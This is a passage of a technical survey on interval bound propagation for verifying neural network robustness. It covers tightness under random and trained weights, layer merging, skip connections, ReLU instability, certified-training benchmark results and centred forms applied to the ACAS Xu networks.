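Every further pair of layers halves the last column. The matrix combines a 45-degree rotation with a reflection and a stretch by √2, so after an odd number of layers the true set is a tilted square. Even the optimal box fits a tilted square poorly, so the ratio doesn't change between the second layer and the third.

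Mao and colleagues call this ratio tightness. For each output, it is the radius of the optimal box divided by the radius of the layerwise box. IBP is exact when the tightness is 1, and its bounds are far wider than the true range when the tightness is near 0. For A + B, the tightness is 1/7.

Unlike excess width, tightness does not depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying every entry of W1 by ten makes the excess width ten times larger, but both radii grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods for provably robust networks, also uses this ratio to compare trained ReLU networks.

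### When the layerwise box is exact

The absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values exactly when no two terms have opposite signs. For two layers, IBP is therefore exact on every input box if and only if, for each input and each output, the paths between them are all nonnegative or all nonpositive. In the example above, both paths from x to the first output are positive, but the two paths from y have opposite signs. All of the excess in that output comes from y, which does not affect its true value.

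Networks without negative weights always meet the condition, and some networks with negative weights do too. If W1 has rows (1, −1) and (2, −1) and W2 has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −2), the product W2W1 has rows (3, −2) and (−5, 3). Taking absolute values before multiplying gives rows (3, 2) and (5, 3), which match the product's entries in absolute value, so computing interval bounds layer by layer gives the same result as using the product directly.

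The condition is still very restrictive. Suppose W2W1 is a d × d matrix and no weight is zero. The path from input j to output i through the first hidden neuron has the sign of v_i1 times the sign of w_1j. If IBP is exact, all other paths from j to i have the same sign, and so does the entry of W2W1 in row i and column j. Each entry's sign is therefore a row sign times a column sign. There are d row signs and d column signs, but reversing all of them leaves the matrix's signs unchanged, so only 2d − 1 independent sign choices determine the signs of all d² entries. When d is 100, that is 199 choices for 10,000 entries.

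Mao and colleagues reach the same count by considering the four entries where two rows cross two columns. In an exact network, the signs of these entries must multiply to +1, so any three determine the fourth. The signs in the first row and first column therefore determine all the other signs in the matrix.

Reversing the signs of suitable inputs, hidden neurons and outputs turns an exact network of this kind into one with only positive weights. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that nonnegative weights considerably reduce what a network can represent. They offer the sign restriction as an explanation for why networks lose accuracy when they are trained to have tight interval bounds.

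The count assumes that no weights are zero. If W1 is the identity matrix, each input reaches each output along only one path, so nothing can cancel and W2 may have any signs. Adding layers makes the sign condition harder to meet. With three or more layers, the number of paths between an input and an output is the product of the widths of all the hidden layers, and all of those paths must have the same sign.

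### Random weights

Networks usually start training with random weights, whose signs agree only by chance. For two layers with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero, Mao and colleagues calculate tightness as the average radius of the optimal box divided by the average radius of the layerwise box.

Let the hidden layer have d neurons, and let the weights in the two layers have standard deviations σ1 and σ2. The average absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. A path's weight is the product of two such variables, one from each layer, so its average absolute value is (2/π)σ1σ2. The layerwise box sums the absolute weights of d paths for each input, which gives an average of (2/π)dσ1σ2.

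The optimal box adds the paths with their signs. The sum then behaves like a random walk of d steps, and its typical size grows like √d instead of d. More precisely, its average absolute value is close to √(2d/π)·σ1σ2. The ratio of the two averages is about √(π/(2d)). In exact form, with Γ the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, the tightness is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)).

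For a hidden layer of 500 neurons, the value is about 0.056, so the layerwise box is 18 times too wide after only two layers. One line at the end of the published proof gives the constant for the inverse of τ at large d as 1/√π. It should be √(2/π), but the error doesn't affect the formula or the value 0.056.

The standard deviations cancel out of τ, so rescaling the initial weights can shrink the box but cannot make IBP tighter. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) identifies exploding interval bounds at initialization as the reason earlier training methods needed long warm-up periods. It measures how much the box grows from one layer to the next, and smaller initial weights do slow that growth. For affine layers of width n, a standard deviation of √(π/2)/n would keep the box at a constant size. But the length of an ordinary signal would then shrink by a factor of √(2n/π)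 at each layer, or about 18 at width 500. The true range would shrink with it, so the layerwise box would be as loose as before relative to that range.

For deeper networks, Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of L layers is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is the smallest hidden width. Their proof groups the layers in pairs and counts the loss inside each pair but not between pairs. For Gaussian weights, the exact tightness is lower still. A Gaussian matrix multiplies the length of any fixed vector by a random factor that does not depend on the vector's direction, so the averages for successive layers multiply. The tightness is therefore the product of τ over the widths of all L − 1 hidden layers, compared with about L/2 factors in the published bound. At width 500, ten layers have a tightness of about 5 × 10^(−12), whereas the published bound only shows that it is below 6 × 10^(−7).

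### Random rotations in many dimensions

Part of the growth of a box under Gaussian weights is real, because a Gaussian matrix stretches some directions. Orthogonal matrices, a common choice for initial weights, avoid this stretching because they preserve every length, as rotations do in the plane. Yet Krukowski and colleagues prove that a random orthogonal layer of width n multiplies the radius of the box by about √(2n/π).

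This factor comes from the average size of the entries in a random orthogonal matrix. Each row is a random vector V of length 1. If the old box has radius 1 in every coordinate, the new radius is R = |V_1| + … + |V_n|. Dividing a vector g of n independent standard Gaussian numbers by its length produces such a V. Each |g_i| averages √(2/π) and the length of g is close to √n, so each |V_i| averages about √(2/(πn)). The sum of n such terms therefore averages about √(2n/π).

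Krukowski and colleagues also need R to stay close to its average, so that all the coordinates grow by nearly the same factor. Their lemma gives the variance of R as about 1 + 1/π, or 1.32, for large n, but the variance actually tends to 1 − 3/π, or about 0.045. Since |g_1·g_2| averages 2/π, the squared length of g averages n, and the length is independent of the direction, |V_1·V_2| averages 2/(πn). R² therefore averages 1 + 2(n − 1)/π, and subtracting the square of R's average, which is close to (2n + 1)/π, gives the correct variance. The theorem still holds because this variance is smaller than the one used in its proof, which means the coordinates grow even more evenly.

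After k layers, the layerwise box has a radius of about (2n/π)^(k/2). The optimal box has a radius of only about √(2n/π) for any number of layers, because a product of random orthogonal matrices is itself a random orthogonal matrix. At width 100, one layer multiplies the radius by about 8, so after five layers the layerwise radius is about 33,000 and the optimal radius is still about 8.

The exact average of R turns out to be 1/τ(n), the inverse of the tightness that Mao and colleagues found for two Gaussian layers. As a result, L equally wide layers have a tightness of τ(n)^(L−1) under both kinds of random weights:

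| Width n | Tightness of two layers | Growth per orthogonal layer | Tightness of ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 1.27 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 2.59 | 2 × 10^(−4) |
| 100 | 0.125 | 8.0 | 7 × 10^(−9) |
| 500 | 0.056 | 17.9 | 5 × 10^(−12) |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 25.2 | 2 × 10^(−13) |

In the plane, the factor depends on the angle of rotation and averages 1.27. In n dimensions, the worst possible factor is √n and the average is about 80% of that. Nearly every orthogonal matrix comes close to the average because the variance is small. Matrices that only reorder the coordinates cause no growth, but a random orthogonal matrix at width 500 is almost never close to such a matrix.

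Training can change this starting point. Mao and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, including the IBP bound in the training objective pushes the weights towards higher tightness. The proof assumes that the tightness is the same throughout the network's matrix, and it also limits how sensitive the optimal box can be to the weights relative to the layerwise box. It does not show how far training moves the weights.

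### Merging adjacent layers

The remedy that takes the least computation is to multiply the layers' weight matrices together before applying IBP. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that two adjacent affine layers can always be merged into one. The merged layer has matrix W2W1 and bias W2b1 + b2, and IBP applied to it returns the optimal box. In the example with x + y and x − y, the merged matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and IBP gives the exact bounds, [−2, 2]. For a strict guarantee about the original network, the calculation must also allow for rounding in the merged weights.

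Merging does not always narrow the bounds. Verification software often merges batch normalization, which in a trained network multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. *DNNV* (2021), a framework that prepares networks for different verifiers, combines it with the preceding convolution or fully connected layer. The matrix of a batch normalization has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so each input still reaches each output along one path. Nothing can cancel, and the interval bounds stay the same. Merging does reduce the number of operations and allows the use of verifiers that do not support batch normalization.

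Boxes can grow in a bottleneck, where a wide layer feeds a narrow one that feeds another wide one, even when the layers reproduce every data point exactly. Mao and colleagues consider data with d coordinates that all lie in a random k-dimensional subspace, where k is much smaller than d. One layer compresses each data point to k numbers, and the next restores the original d coordinates without error. For a box around a data point, however, the layerwise radius grows by a factor of about 2k/π and the optimal radius by about √(2k/π). For k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8.

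Merging the two layers removes the difference between 64 and 8, but not the remaining factor of 8, which arises because the sides of the input box do not line up with the subspace. Merging can also take much more memory and computation. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the two separate matrices have 2 million entries in total and the merged one has 100 million. If only a few outputs matter, multiplying just their rows of W2 by W1 takes less computation than forming the whole product.

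In a classifier the outputs that matter are differences between class scores. This is the case in which Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last affine layer, and the typical saving is easy to estimate. Suppose that hidden neuron k has radius r_k, and that its weights are a_k in the score of the true class and b_k in the score of a rival. The difference between the two scores then has the radius:

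- with separate bounds on the scores: Σ_k (|a_k| + |b_k|) r_k
- with the subtraction merged into the layer: Σ_k |b_k − a_k| r_k

The merger reduces the radius only where a_k and b_k have the same sign. For independent Gaussian weights of equal scale, the average of |b_k − a_k| is 1/√2 times the average of |a_k| + |b_k|, so the radius falls by about 29%. The merger takes almost no extra computation, and *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) assumes it in its description of IBP.

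Merging the subtraction also avoids a problem with boxes around the class scores. Even the smallest such box may be too crude to prove robustness, because it doesn't capture how the scores vary together. Mao and colleagues prove that a continuous classifier is robust on an input box exactly when the optimal box around the score differences contains only negative numbers. A box at the output is therefore precise enough, and the harmful loss of precision comes from the boxes IBP computes at earlier layers.

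An activation function between two affine layers generally prevents merging them. Bounding suitable sums of neurons can then recover some of the precision lost by bounding each neuron separately. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) suggests bounding the combinations of neurons that the next weight matrix stretches most, in addition to the individual neurons. Each of these bounds requires solving an optimization problem, so the method takes much more computation than IBP.

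### Skip connections

Many deep networks contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. A block with one affine layer then computes x + Wx + b. IBP bounds x and Wx + b separately and adds their radii, which gives r + |W|r. Because both parts depend on the same x, the optimal radius is |I + W|r, where I is the identity matrix.

The two results differ only in how they treat the diagonal entries of W, because the skip connection adds each coordinate only to itself. If W_ii is positive or zero, the two results agree in coordinate i. If W_ii is negative, the skip connection and the layer partly cancel, but IBP does not account for the cancellation. When W = −I and b = 0, the block computes x − x, the simplest example of the dependency problem.

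A single block of this kind usually adds little excess, but stacking blocks compounds it much as stacking plain layers does. Take ten blocks of width 500 whose affine layers have independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/500. IBP multiplies the radius by about 19 in each block, with about 18 coming from the affine layer and 1 from the skip connection, while the length of the true signal grows by a factor of only about √2. The tightness after ten blocks is roughly 10^(−10), which is higher than the 5 × 10^(−12) of ten plain layers but no more useful.

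Skip connections do help if the layers inside the blocks have small weights. When the absolute weights in every row of W add up to a/L, a stack of L blocks multiplies the radius by at most (1 + a/L)^L, which never exceeds e^a. Each block then resembles one short step of Moore's solver, where the growth also approaches a fixed limit as the steps become shorter and more numerous.

Practical residual networks do not seem to be in this favourable range when training starts. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) compares three networks on CIFAR-10 by their initial IBP loss, a training loss computed from the interval bounds. The loss of a seven-layer convolutional network is almost a hundred times that of a five-layer one, and the loss of PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network with skip connections, is several orders of magnitude above both. The residual network is also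 much deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the skip connections, but it does show that they do not offset the effect of depth. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, warn that the excess in such a network can grow until the numbers overflow before the loss is calculated. They therefore add a loss on the bounds of an intermediate layer, where the numbers are still finite.

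If both branches of a block are affine, merging works here too, and the merged matrix is I + W. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) rewrites sums of affine branches as single affine layers, which turns a ReLU network with skip connections into a plain sequence of layers that computes the same function. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) leaves the network as it is and works backwards from the output, expressing it in terms of earlier neurons. It follows each branch separately to the start of the block and adds the two coefficients of each neuron there. For the block that computes x − x, the coefficients 1 and −1 sum to 0.

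## ReLU layers: what clipping removes and what it adds

The linear theory applies to a ReLU network if the input box is so small that no neuron switches between passing its input on and returning zero. In a larger box, some neurons switch, and the excess also depends on where each neuron's interval lies relative to zero.

### Active, inactive and unstable neurons

A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. There are three cases:

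- active neuron (l ≥ 0): the output is [l, u], so the whole width passes through
- inactive neuron (u ≤ 0): the output is exactly 0, so the width vanishes
- unstable neuron (l < 0 < u): the output is [0, u], so the width falls from u − l to u

Like any monotone activation, a ReLU adds no excess width to the neuron's own interval. It removes any excess from earlier layers that lies below zero and keeps any that lies above. Suppose that a neuron's true input range is [−1, 1] and IBP computes [−3, 2]. The excess width is 3, with 2 below the true range and 1 above it. After the ReLU, the true range is [0, 1] and the computed range is [0, 2], so the excess width falls to 1.

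Excess can also put a neuron in the wrong category. If the true input range is [1, 3] and the computed one is [−1, 5], the neuron is active for every permitted input but counts as unstable. If the true range is [−3, −1] and the computed one is [−5, 1], the neuron always outputs 0, yet IBP passes [0, 1] to the next layer, which widens every interval the neuron feeds. With looser bounds, more neurons in the same network therefore count as unstable.

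Whether a ReLU is stable matters most to verifiers that propagate linear expressions instead of boxes. A stable ReLU is linear, since it either copies its input or returns zero, so expressions pass through it exactly. An unstable one needs an approximation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the box that IBP uses to enclose the graph of an unstable ReLU with the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing the graph. For inputs in [−1, 1], the box has area 2 and the hull is a triangle of area 1/2. In the triangle, an input of −1 can only give an output of 0, whereas the box allows any output in [0, 1] for any input.

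*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier that runs IBP first, then uses a linear method called CROWN to compute tighter bounds for only the unstable neurons. The stated reason is that IBP's bounds for stable neurons are already as tight as CROWN's, but this is not true in general. If the two-layer example whose outputs are 2x and 2y is given a ReLU after each layer and 10 is added to every bias, all the neurons are active, but IBP still gives the outputs a radius of 4 instead of 2. The shortcut does little harm, though, because a linear expression passes through a stable neuron the same way however wide the neuron's interval is.

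### Two functions from the same two neurons

Let x range over [−1, 1], and let two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Both are unstable, and both have the output interval [0, 1]. Adding and subtracting them gives two familiar functions:

| Formula | Function | IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | \|x\| | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | x | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |

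At least one of the two neurons is always zero, so their possible values form an L along two edges of the unit square. IBP replaces the L with the whole square. The sum equals 2 only at (1, 1), which is not on the L, while the difference takes its extreme values at the ends of the L, (1, 0) and (0, 1). IBP therefore overestimates the sum but bounds the difference exactly, so the looseness of the bounds depends on the weights of the next layer.

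The sign condition for affine layers predicts this outcome. The two paths from x to the sum have weights 1 and −1, while both paths to the difference have weight 1. If all paths from each input to an output have the same sign, a single corner of the input box gives every hidden neuron the value used in the output's upper bound, and the opposite corner gives the values used in the lower bound. IBP is then exact with ReLUs too.

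For |x| on an interval [l, u] that contains zero, the excess width is the smaller of |l| and u. The excess is zero when the interval lies on one side of zero, so if [−1, 1] is split at zero, interval bounds give the exact range [0, 1] on each half.

### A robust classifier that intervals cannot certify

A classifier can label a number x by the sign of |x| − 1. It labels −2 and 2 positive and 0 negative, and none of these labels changes if the input moves by less than 1. For inputs within a of 0, where a is below 1, the true output range is [−1, a − 1], which is entirely negative. IBP returns [−1, 2a − 1], so it can prove robustness only when a is below 1/2.

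Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show a small network on which interval arithmetic fails more completely. The network is robust on the intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3], but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] for all three. The boxes begin to overlap after the second affine layer, where the true values are still separate.

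Mirman and colleagues also prove that no ReLU network avoids the problem completely. For a dataset of three points on a line, every network that classifies the points has some valid robustness property that IBP cannot prove. Avoiding the problem would require IBP proofs for all boxes inside the three regions, however close they come to the boundary. Earlier work they cite shows that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function with interval bounds as accurate as desired. For any single radius below 1, IBP can therefore prove some network robust, but no one network works for all such radii.

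Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem seems a weak explanation on its own, since practical tests fix one radius in advance. Their theorem about networks with a single hidden layer is a better one. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, IBP cannot prove any such network robust at radius α on all of them, even though some of these networks are robust there. The threshold is 9 points at radius 0.5 and 25 at radius 0.1.

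The proof tracks the slope that each hidden neuron contributes. To change sign at every point, the function has to reverse direction repeatedly, and each reversal needs neurons whose slopes offset those of the neurons already active. The true slope is the signed sum of these contributions, so it can stay moderate. IBP adds their absolute values, and that total keeps growing towards one end of the line or the other.

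### How large the excess can become

Csendes (2024), in *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks*, gives three sufficient conditions for a fully connected ReLU network to have no excess: the input intervals have zero width, the sign condition holds, or every output passes through a ReLU whose argument is negative. Csendes adds that full-size networks for real problems can hardly meet these conditions. Active ReLUs do not reduce the excess. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) equals x − x, so its excess width is again 2.

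Csendes also bounds the excess width using the number of layers n (including the output layer), the number of neurons per hidden layer m and the largest absolute weight W. For even n, the published bound is (2m)^(n/2) · W^n times the sum of the input widths. This formula needs correcting, because Csendes presents the bound as sharp, but in the example just given, where n = m = 2 and W = 1, the formula gives 4 and the excess is 2.

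For deeper networks the formula can be too low. For example, suppose a network has three hidden layers of 10 neurons, one output and positive inputs. Every weight is 1, except that half of the weights into the output are −1. All the neurons in the last hidden layer have the same value, so the output is always 0. IBP multiplies the width by 10 in each layer after the first, so its output interval is 1,000 times as wide as the input intervals combined. The limit given by the published formula is only 400 times.

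Counting paths gives a valid bound of m^(n−1) · W^n times the sum of the input widths. This bound equals 2 in the small example and 1,000 in the larger one. Csendes's advice to keep weights small and layers few still follows from it, although smaller weights do not necessarily increase tightness.

### The growth of boxes before training

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* calculates how quickly boxes widen in a ReLU network with random weights. An affine layer with n inputs multiplies the average width by n times the average absolute weight. The ReLU then halves this width if intervals are equally likely to lie on either side of zero.

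The factor of one half comes from the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. An interval [l, u] and its mirror image [−u, −l] each have width u − l. After the ReLU, their widths are ReLU(u) − ReLU(l) and ReLU(−l) − ReLU(−u), which by the identity add up to u − l, half their combined width before clipping.

ReLU networks often start with weights of variance 2/n, which keeps ordinary signals at a steady size. If these weights are Gaussian, their average absolute value is 2/√(πn). Multiplying by n and halving gives a growth factor of √(n/π) per layer, or about 13 at width 512. After five such layers, the box is about 340,000 times as wide.

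Almost all of this growth is overestimation. The same choice of variance also keeps the length of small perturbations steady, so the true range stays about the same size from one hidden layer to the next. Mao and colleagues find that two layers with a ReLU between them have an expected tightness about √2 times that of the corresponding linear network. In wide layers, the ReLU network's expected tightness comes to √(π/n), the inverse of the growth factor.

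The factor of √2 arises because a random half of the hidden neurons is inactive. The layerwise radius adds up absolute path weights, so it falls by half. The optimal radius behaves like a random walk with half as many steps, so it falls only by a factor of √2. In simulations, Mao and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.417 for fully connected networks and 1.423 for convolutional ones, against a predicted 1.414. With ReLUs, the layerwise box at width 500 is about 13 times too wide after two layers instead of 18, which is still too loose to be useful.

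Wide boxes also make almost every neuron look unstable. When a box is much wider than the values at its centre, most intervals are about [−r, r] before the ReLU and [0, r] after it, with centre r/2 and radius r/2. The next layer multiplies the centres by weights with random signs, so they partly cancel, but it multiplies the radii by the absolute values of the weights, so they add up. At width 512 the new radius is about 18 times the typical size of the new centre, so nearly every interval contains zero. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* also notes that almost all neurons are unstable when training begins.

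To prevent this growth, the paper initializes the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor 1. Under Xavier initialization, a common default, the factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. As in the affine case, the smaller weights do not change the tightness.

### Local tightness

Because the optimal box of a ReLU network is generally intractable to compute, Mao and colleagues define a local version of tightness. They consider an infinitesimal box around a fixed input, in which no neuron switches between active and inactive. Inactive neurons then output zero and active ones copy their inputs, leaving a chain of matrices.

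Let D_k be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron in layer k and a 0 for each inactive one. For a network with two hidden layers, the local tightness of each output is the corresponding entry of |W3 D2 W2 D1 W1|·1 divided by that of |W3| D2 |W2| D1 |W1|·1, where 1 is the vector of ones. Computing these two vectors takes only matrix multiplications.

Local tightness can be misleading if the actual input box contains a point where neurons switch on or off. For |x|, local tightness is 1 at every x except 0, because only one of the two neurons is active at each of these points. Over the whole interval [−1, 1], however, the true tightness is 1/2.

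Mao and colleagues checked how much this matters with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact but slow method that represents each neuron's state by a yes-or-no variable. They used three-layer convolutional networks trained on MNIST with a perturbation of 0.05. The average relative error was below 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the approximation overestimated local tightness by about 1.2% for the network trained with IBP, and its error was below 0.3% for an adversarially trained network. The networks were small, and their training had already made switching rare, so the approximation may be worse for a network with ordinary training.

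The local measure made it possible to compare training methods. Adversarial training, here with an attack called PGD, searches for a perturbed image that the network gets wrong and trains on that image, without computing any bounds. COLT uses zonotope bounds instead of boxes. IBP-R adds a lightly weighted IBP penalty to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial image. Mao and colleagues obtained these results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, taking the accuracies of COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications:

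| Training | ε | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
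| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

A tightness of 0.001 means the layerwise box is a thousand times too wide, and 0.977 means it is about 2% too wide. At each perturbation size, the higher a method's tightness, the lower its standard accuracy.

At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy despite a tightness of only 0.033, and plain IBP has the lowest certified accuracy. The certification used verifiers much stronger than IBP, and these can handle loose intervals by splitting unstable neurons into cases. High tightness is necessary if IBP itself has to prove robustness, but a network can be provably robust without it.

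### What training on the bounds changes

IBP training tightens the boxes by changing the network's function. As in linear networks, it favours weights whose paths do not cancel. In a ReLU network it can also shrink a box by making neurons inactive, since an inactive neuron contributes no width. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* finds that IBP training strongly favours inactive neurons, which can leave a network with too few active neurons to classify well.

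The paper counters this with batch normalization in every layer, the smaller initial weights, and penalties on wide boxes and on imbalance between active and inactive neurons. With the same 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, these changes reduced the average verified error at ε = 8/255 from 69.4% to 65.6%. But inactive neurons are not always harmful. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, *CTBENCH* finds that two newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, deactivate more neurons than IBP but have better standard and certified accuracy.

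IBP training still lowers accuracy substantially on harder images. In *CTBENCH*, a seven-layer network with ordinary training classifies 91.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. IBP training lowers this to 67.5% at ε = 2/255, with 56.0% certified, and to 48.5% at 8/255, with 35.3% certified. Adversarial training at 2/255 gives 88.7% accuracy, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

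Wider layers recover some of the loss. When Mao and colleagues widened each of the six fully connected hidden layers in an MNIST network from 100 to 400 neurons, certified accuracy rose from 67.7% to 79.9% and tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803. Extra depth helped less. On CIFAR-10, the share of training images that IBP could certify stopped rising after seven layers. In deeper networks, tightness rose again and accuracy fell, apparently because training had to constrain the weights more to offset the depth.

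Another approach, used by SABR, is to train on smaller boxes than those the verifier must later handle. In Mao and colleagues' tests at ε = 2/255, shrinking SABR's box raised both standard and certified accuracy until the box had 40% of the full radius. By then tightness had dropped below 0.5. *CTBENCH* reports a similar pattern across methods. For small perturbations, the networks with the best certified accuracy have a tightness close to 0, but for large perturbations there is no such clear relation.

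The advantage of newer methods also depends on the size of the perturbation. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four IBP-based methods automatically and compared their full range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP gave the best results. At 8/255, all the methods were close, and plain IBP was among the best for users who put standard accuracy first. They conclude that progress at large perturbations has stalled. They also find that tuning on test images, a common practice, inflates published results.

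### Unstable neurons in trained networks

Even narrow input intervals can make some neurons unstable, meaning that the interval entering the ReLU contains zero. Csendes counted the MNIST images for which this happened to at least one neuron in a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. There were 9,178 such images at an interval width of 0.1, 2,389 at 0.01 and 310 at 0.001. The count reached zero only at a width of 10^(−8). Better bounds would not make any of these neurons stable, because intervals in the first layer are already exact.

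In deeper networks, IBP counts some stable neurons as unstable, and *CTBENCH* estimates how many. It feeds 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image through the network and counts the neurons that switch between active and inactive. This count is a lower limit on the number of unstable neurons, and the IBP count is an upper limit. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the limits are 0.97% and 1.26% of neurons after IBP training, 1.37% and 2.82% after SABR, and 1.53% and 3.42% after MTL-IBP. Of the neurons that IBP counts as unstable, up to about a quarter may therefore be stable in the IBP-trained network, and up to just over half in the MTL-IBP network.

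Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, include an adversarially trained network in their comparison. They used a smaller CIFAR-10 network at the same ε and a verifier with tighter bounds than IBP, and they tested certification on 1,000 images:

| Training | Unstable neurons | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 16.7% | 80.1% | 36.7% |
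| IBP | 1.5% | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| MTL-IBP | 7.4% | 71.5% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial with grafting | 5.1% | 73.2% | 51.6% |

A much larger adversarially trained network, with 17 million parameters, had a similar share of unstable neurons (17.3%), but the verifier certified only 0.2% of the images. Attacks failed on 74% of the images, so the network was probably robust on many that the verifier did not certify.

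Grafting, the method in the last row, replaces selected unstable ReLUs with linear functions with learned slopes and offsets. Han and Kim choose neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights, since these loosen the next layer's bounds the most. Combined with a penalty on the remaining unstable neurons, grafting raised the large network's certified accuracy from 0.2% to 51.4% but lowered its standard accuracy from 89.6% to 68.9%. The gain depends on a verifier that carries linear expressions, because these pass through a grafted neuron exactly. Grafting would help plain IBP less, because a linear function does not clip and so passes on the excess from both sides of zero.

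## Aircraft-avoidance networks: centred forms, symbolic bounds and input splitting

Verifying an existing network without retraining it requires better bounds. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 small networks. Each network has five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles for the relative directions of the two aircraft, and their speeds. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons turn these inputs into five scores, one for each possible advisory (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks according to the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

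Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, used these networks to test ReluVal, a verifier built on interval arithmetic. One property they checked covers a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft itself. The score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500 when the distance is above about 55,948, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. The property does not restrict the angles, so its input box is far wider than the small perturbations in image tests. Centred forms do badly on such wide boxes, but this one has only five dimensions, so splitting it is practical.

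### Centred forms

Nobody can rearrange the formula of a 300-neuron network by hand until each variable occurs once. Interval analysis has a general substitute, the centred form, which expands a function around the centre c of the box. The best-known version is Moore's mean value form,

f(c) + F′(X) · (X − c),

where X is the input interval and F′(X) is an interval that contains the derivative at every point of X. With several inputs, the second term becomes a sum over the partial derivatives. The mean value theorem guarantees that the result contains the true range.

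In this form, dependency can widen only F′(X), and the formula multiplies F′(X) by X − c, which is small in a narrow box. If the width of F′(X) shrinks in proportion to the box's width, the excess width shrinks with the square of the box's width. Neumaier defines a method's approximation order as the largest s for which the excess width is at most Cε^s on every box of width at most ε, with the same constant C throughout. Under mild conditions, plain interval evaluation has order 1 and centred forms have order 2.

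The function x(x − 1), with x in [1/4 − w, 1/4 + w], shows the difference:

| w | True width | Width by plain evaluation | Width by mean value form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0104 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 3.5 | 5 |

Up to w = 0.25, the excess is w for plain evaluation and 4w² for the mean value form. The last row illustrates Neumaier's warning that on wide boxes, centred forms usually overestimate a lot and can be worse than plain evaluation.

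The quadratic order also depends on how the formula is written. Moore's original version was f(c) + t(x − c), where t is the change in f from its value at the centre, and Moore conjectured that it always had order 2. Alefeld and Rokne (1981), in *On the Evaluation of Rational Functions in Interval Arithmetic*, give a counterexample, (1 + x)/(2 + x) around c = 0. If a program computes the change as (1 + x)/(2 + x) − 1/2, the dependency remains, and the excess width for x in [−0.1, 0.1] is about 0.1. Writing the same change as x · 1/(2(2 + x)) reduces the excess to 0.0025. Eldon Hansen had already proved the conjecture for formulas that factor out x − c in this way. For the mean value form, Alefeld and Rokne require the width of F′(X) to be at most a constant times the width of X.

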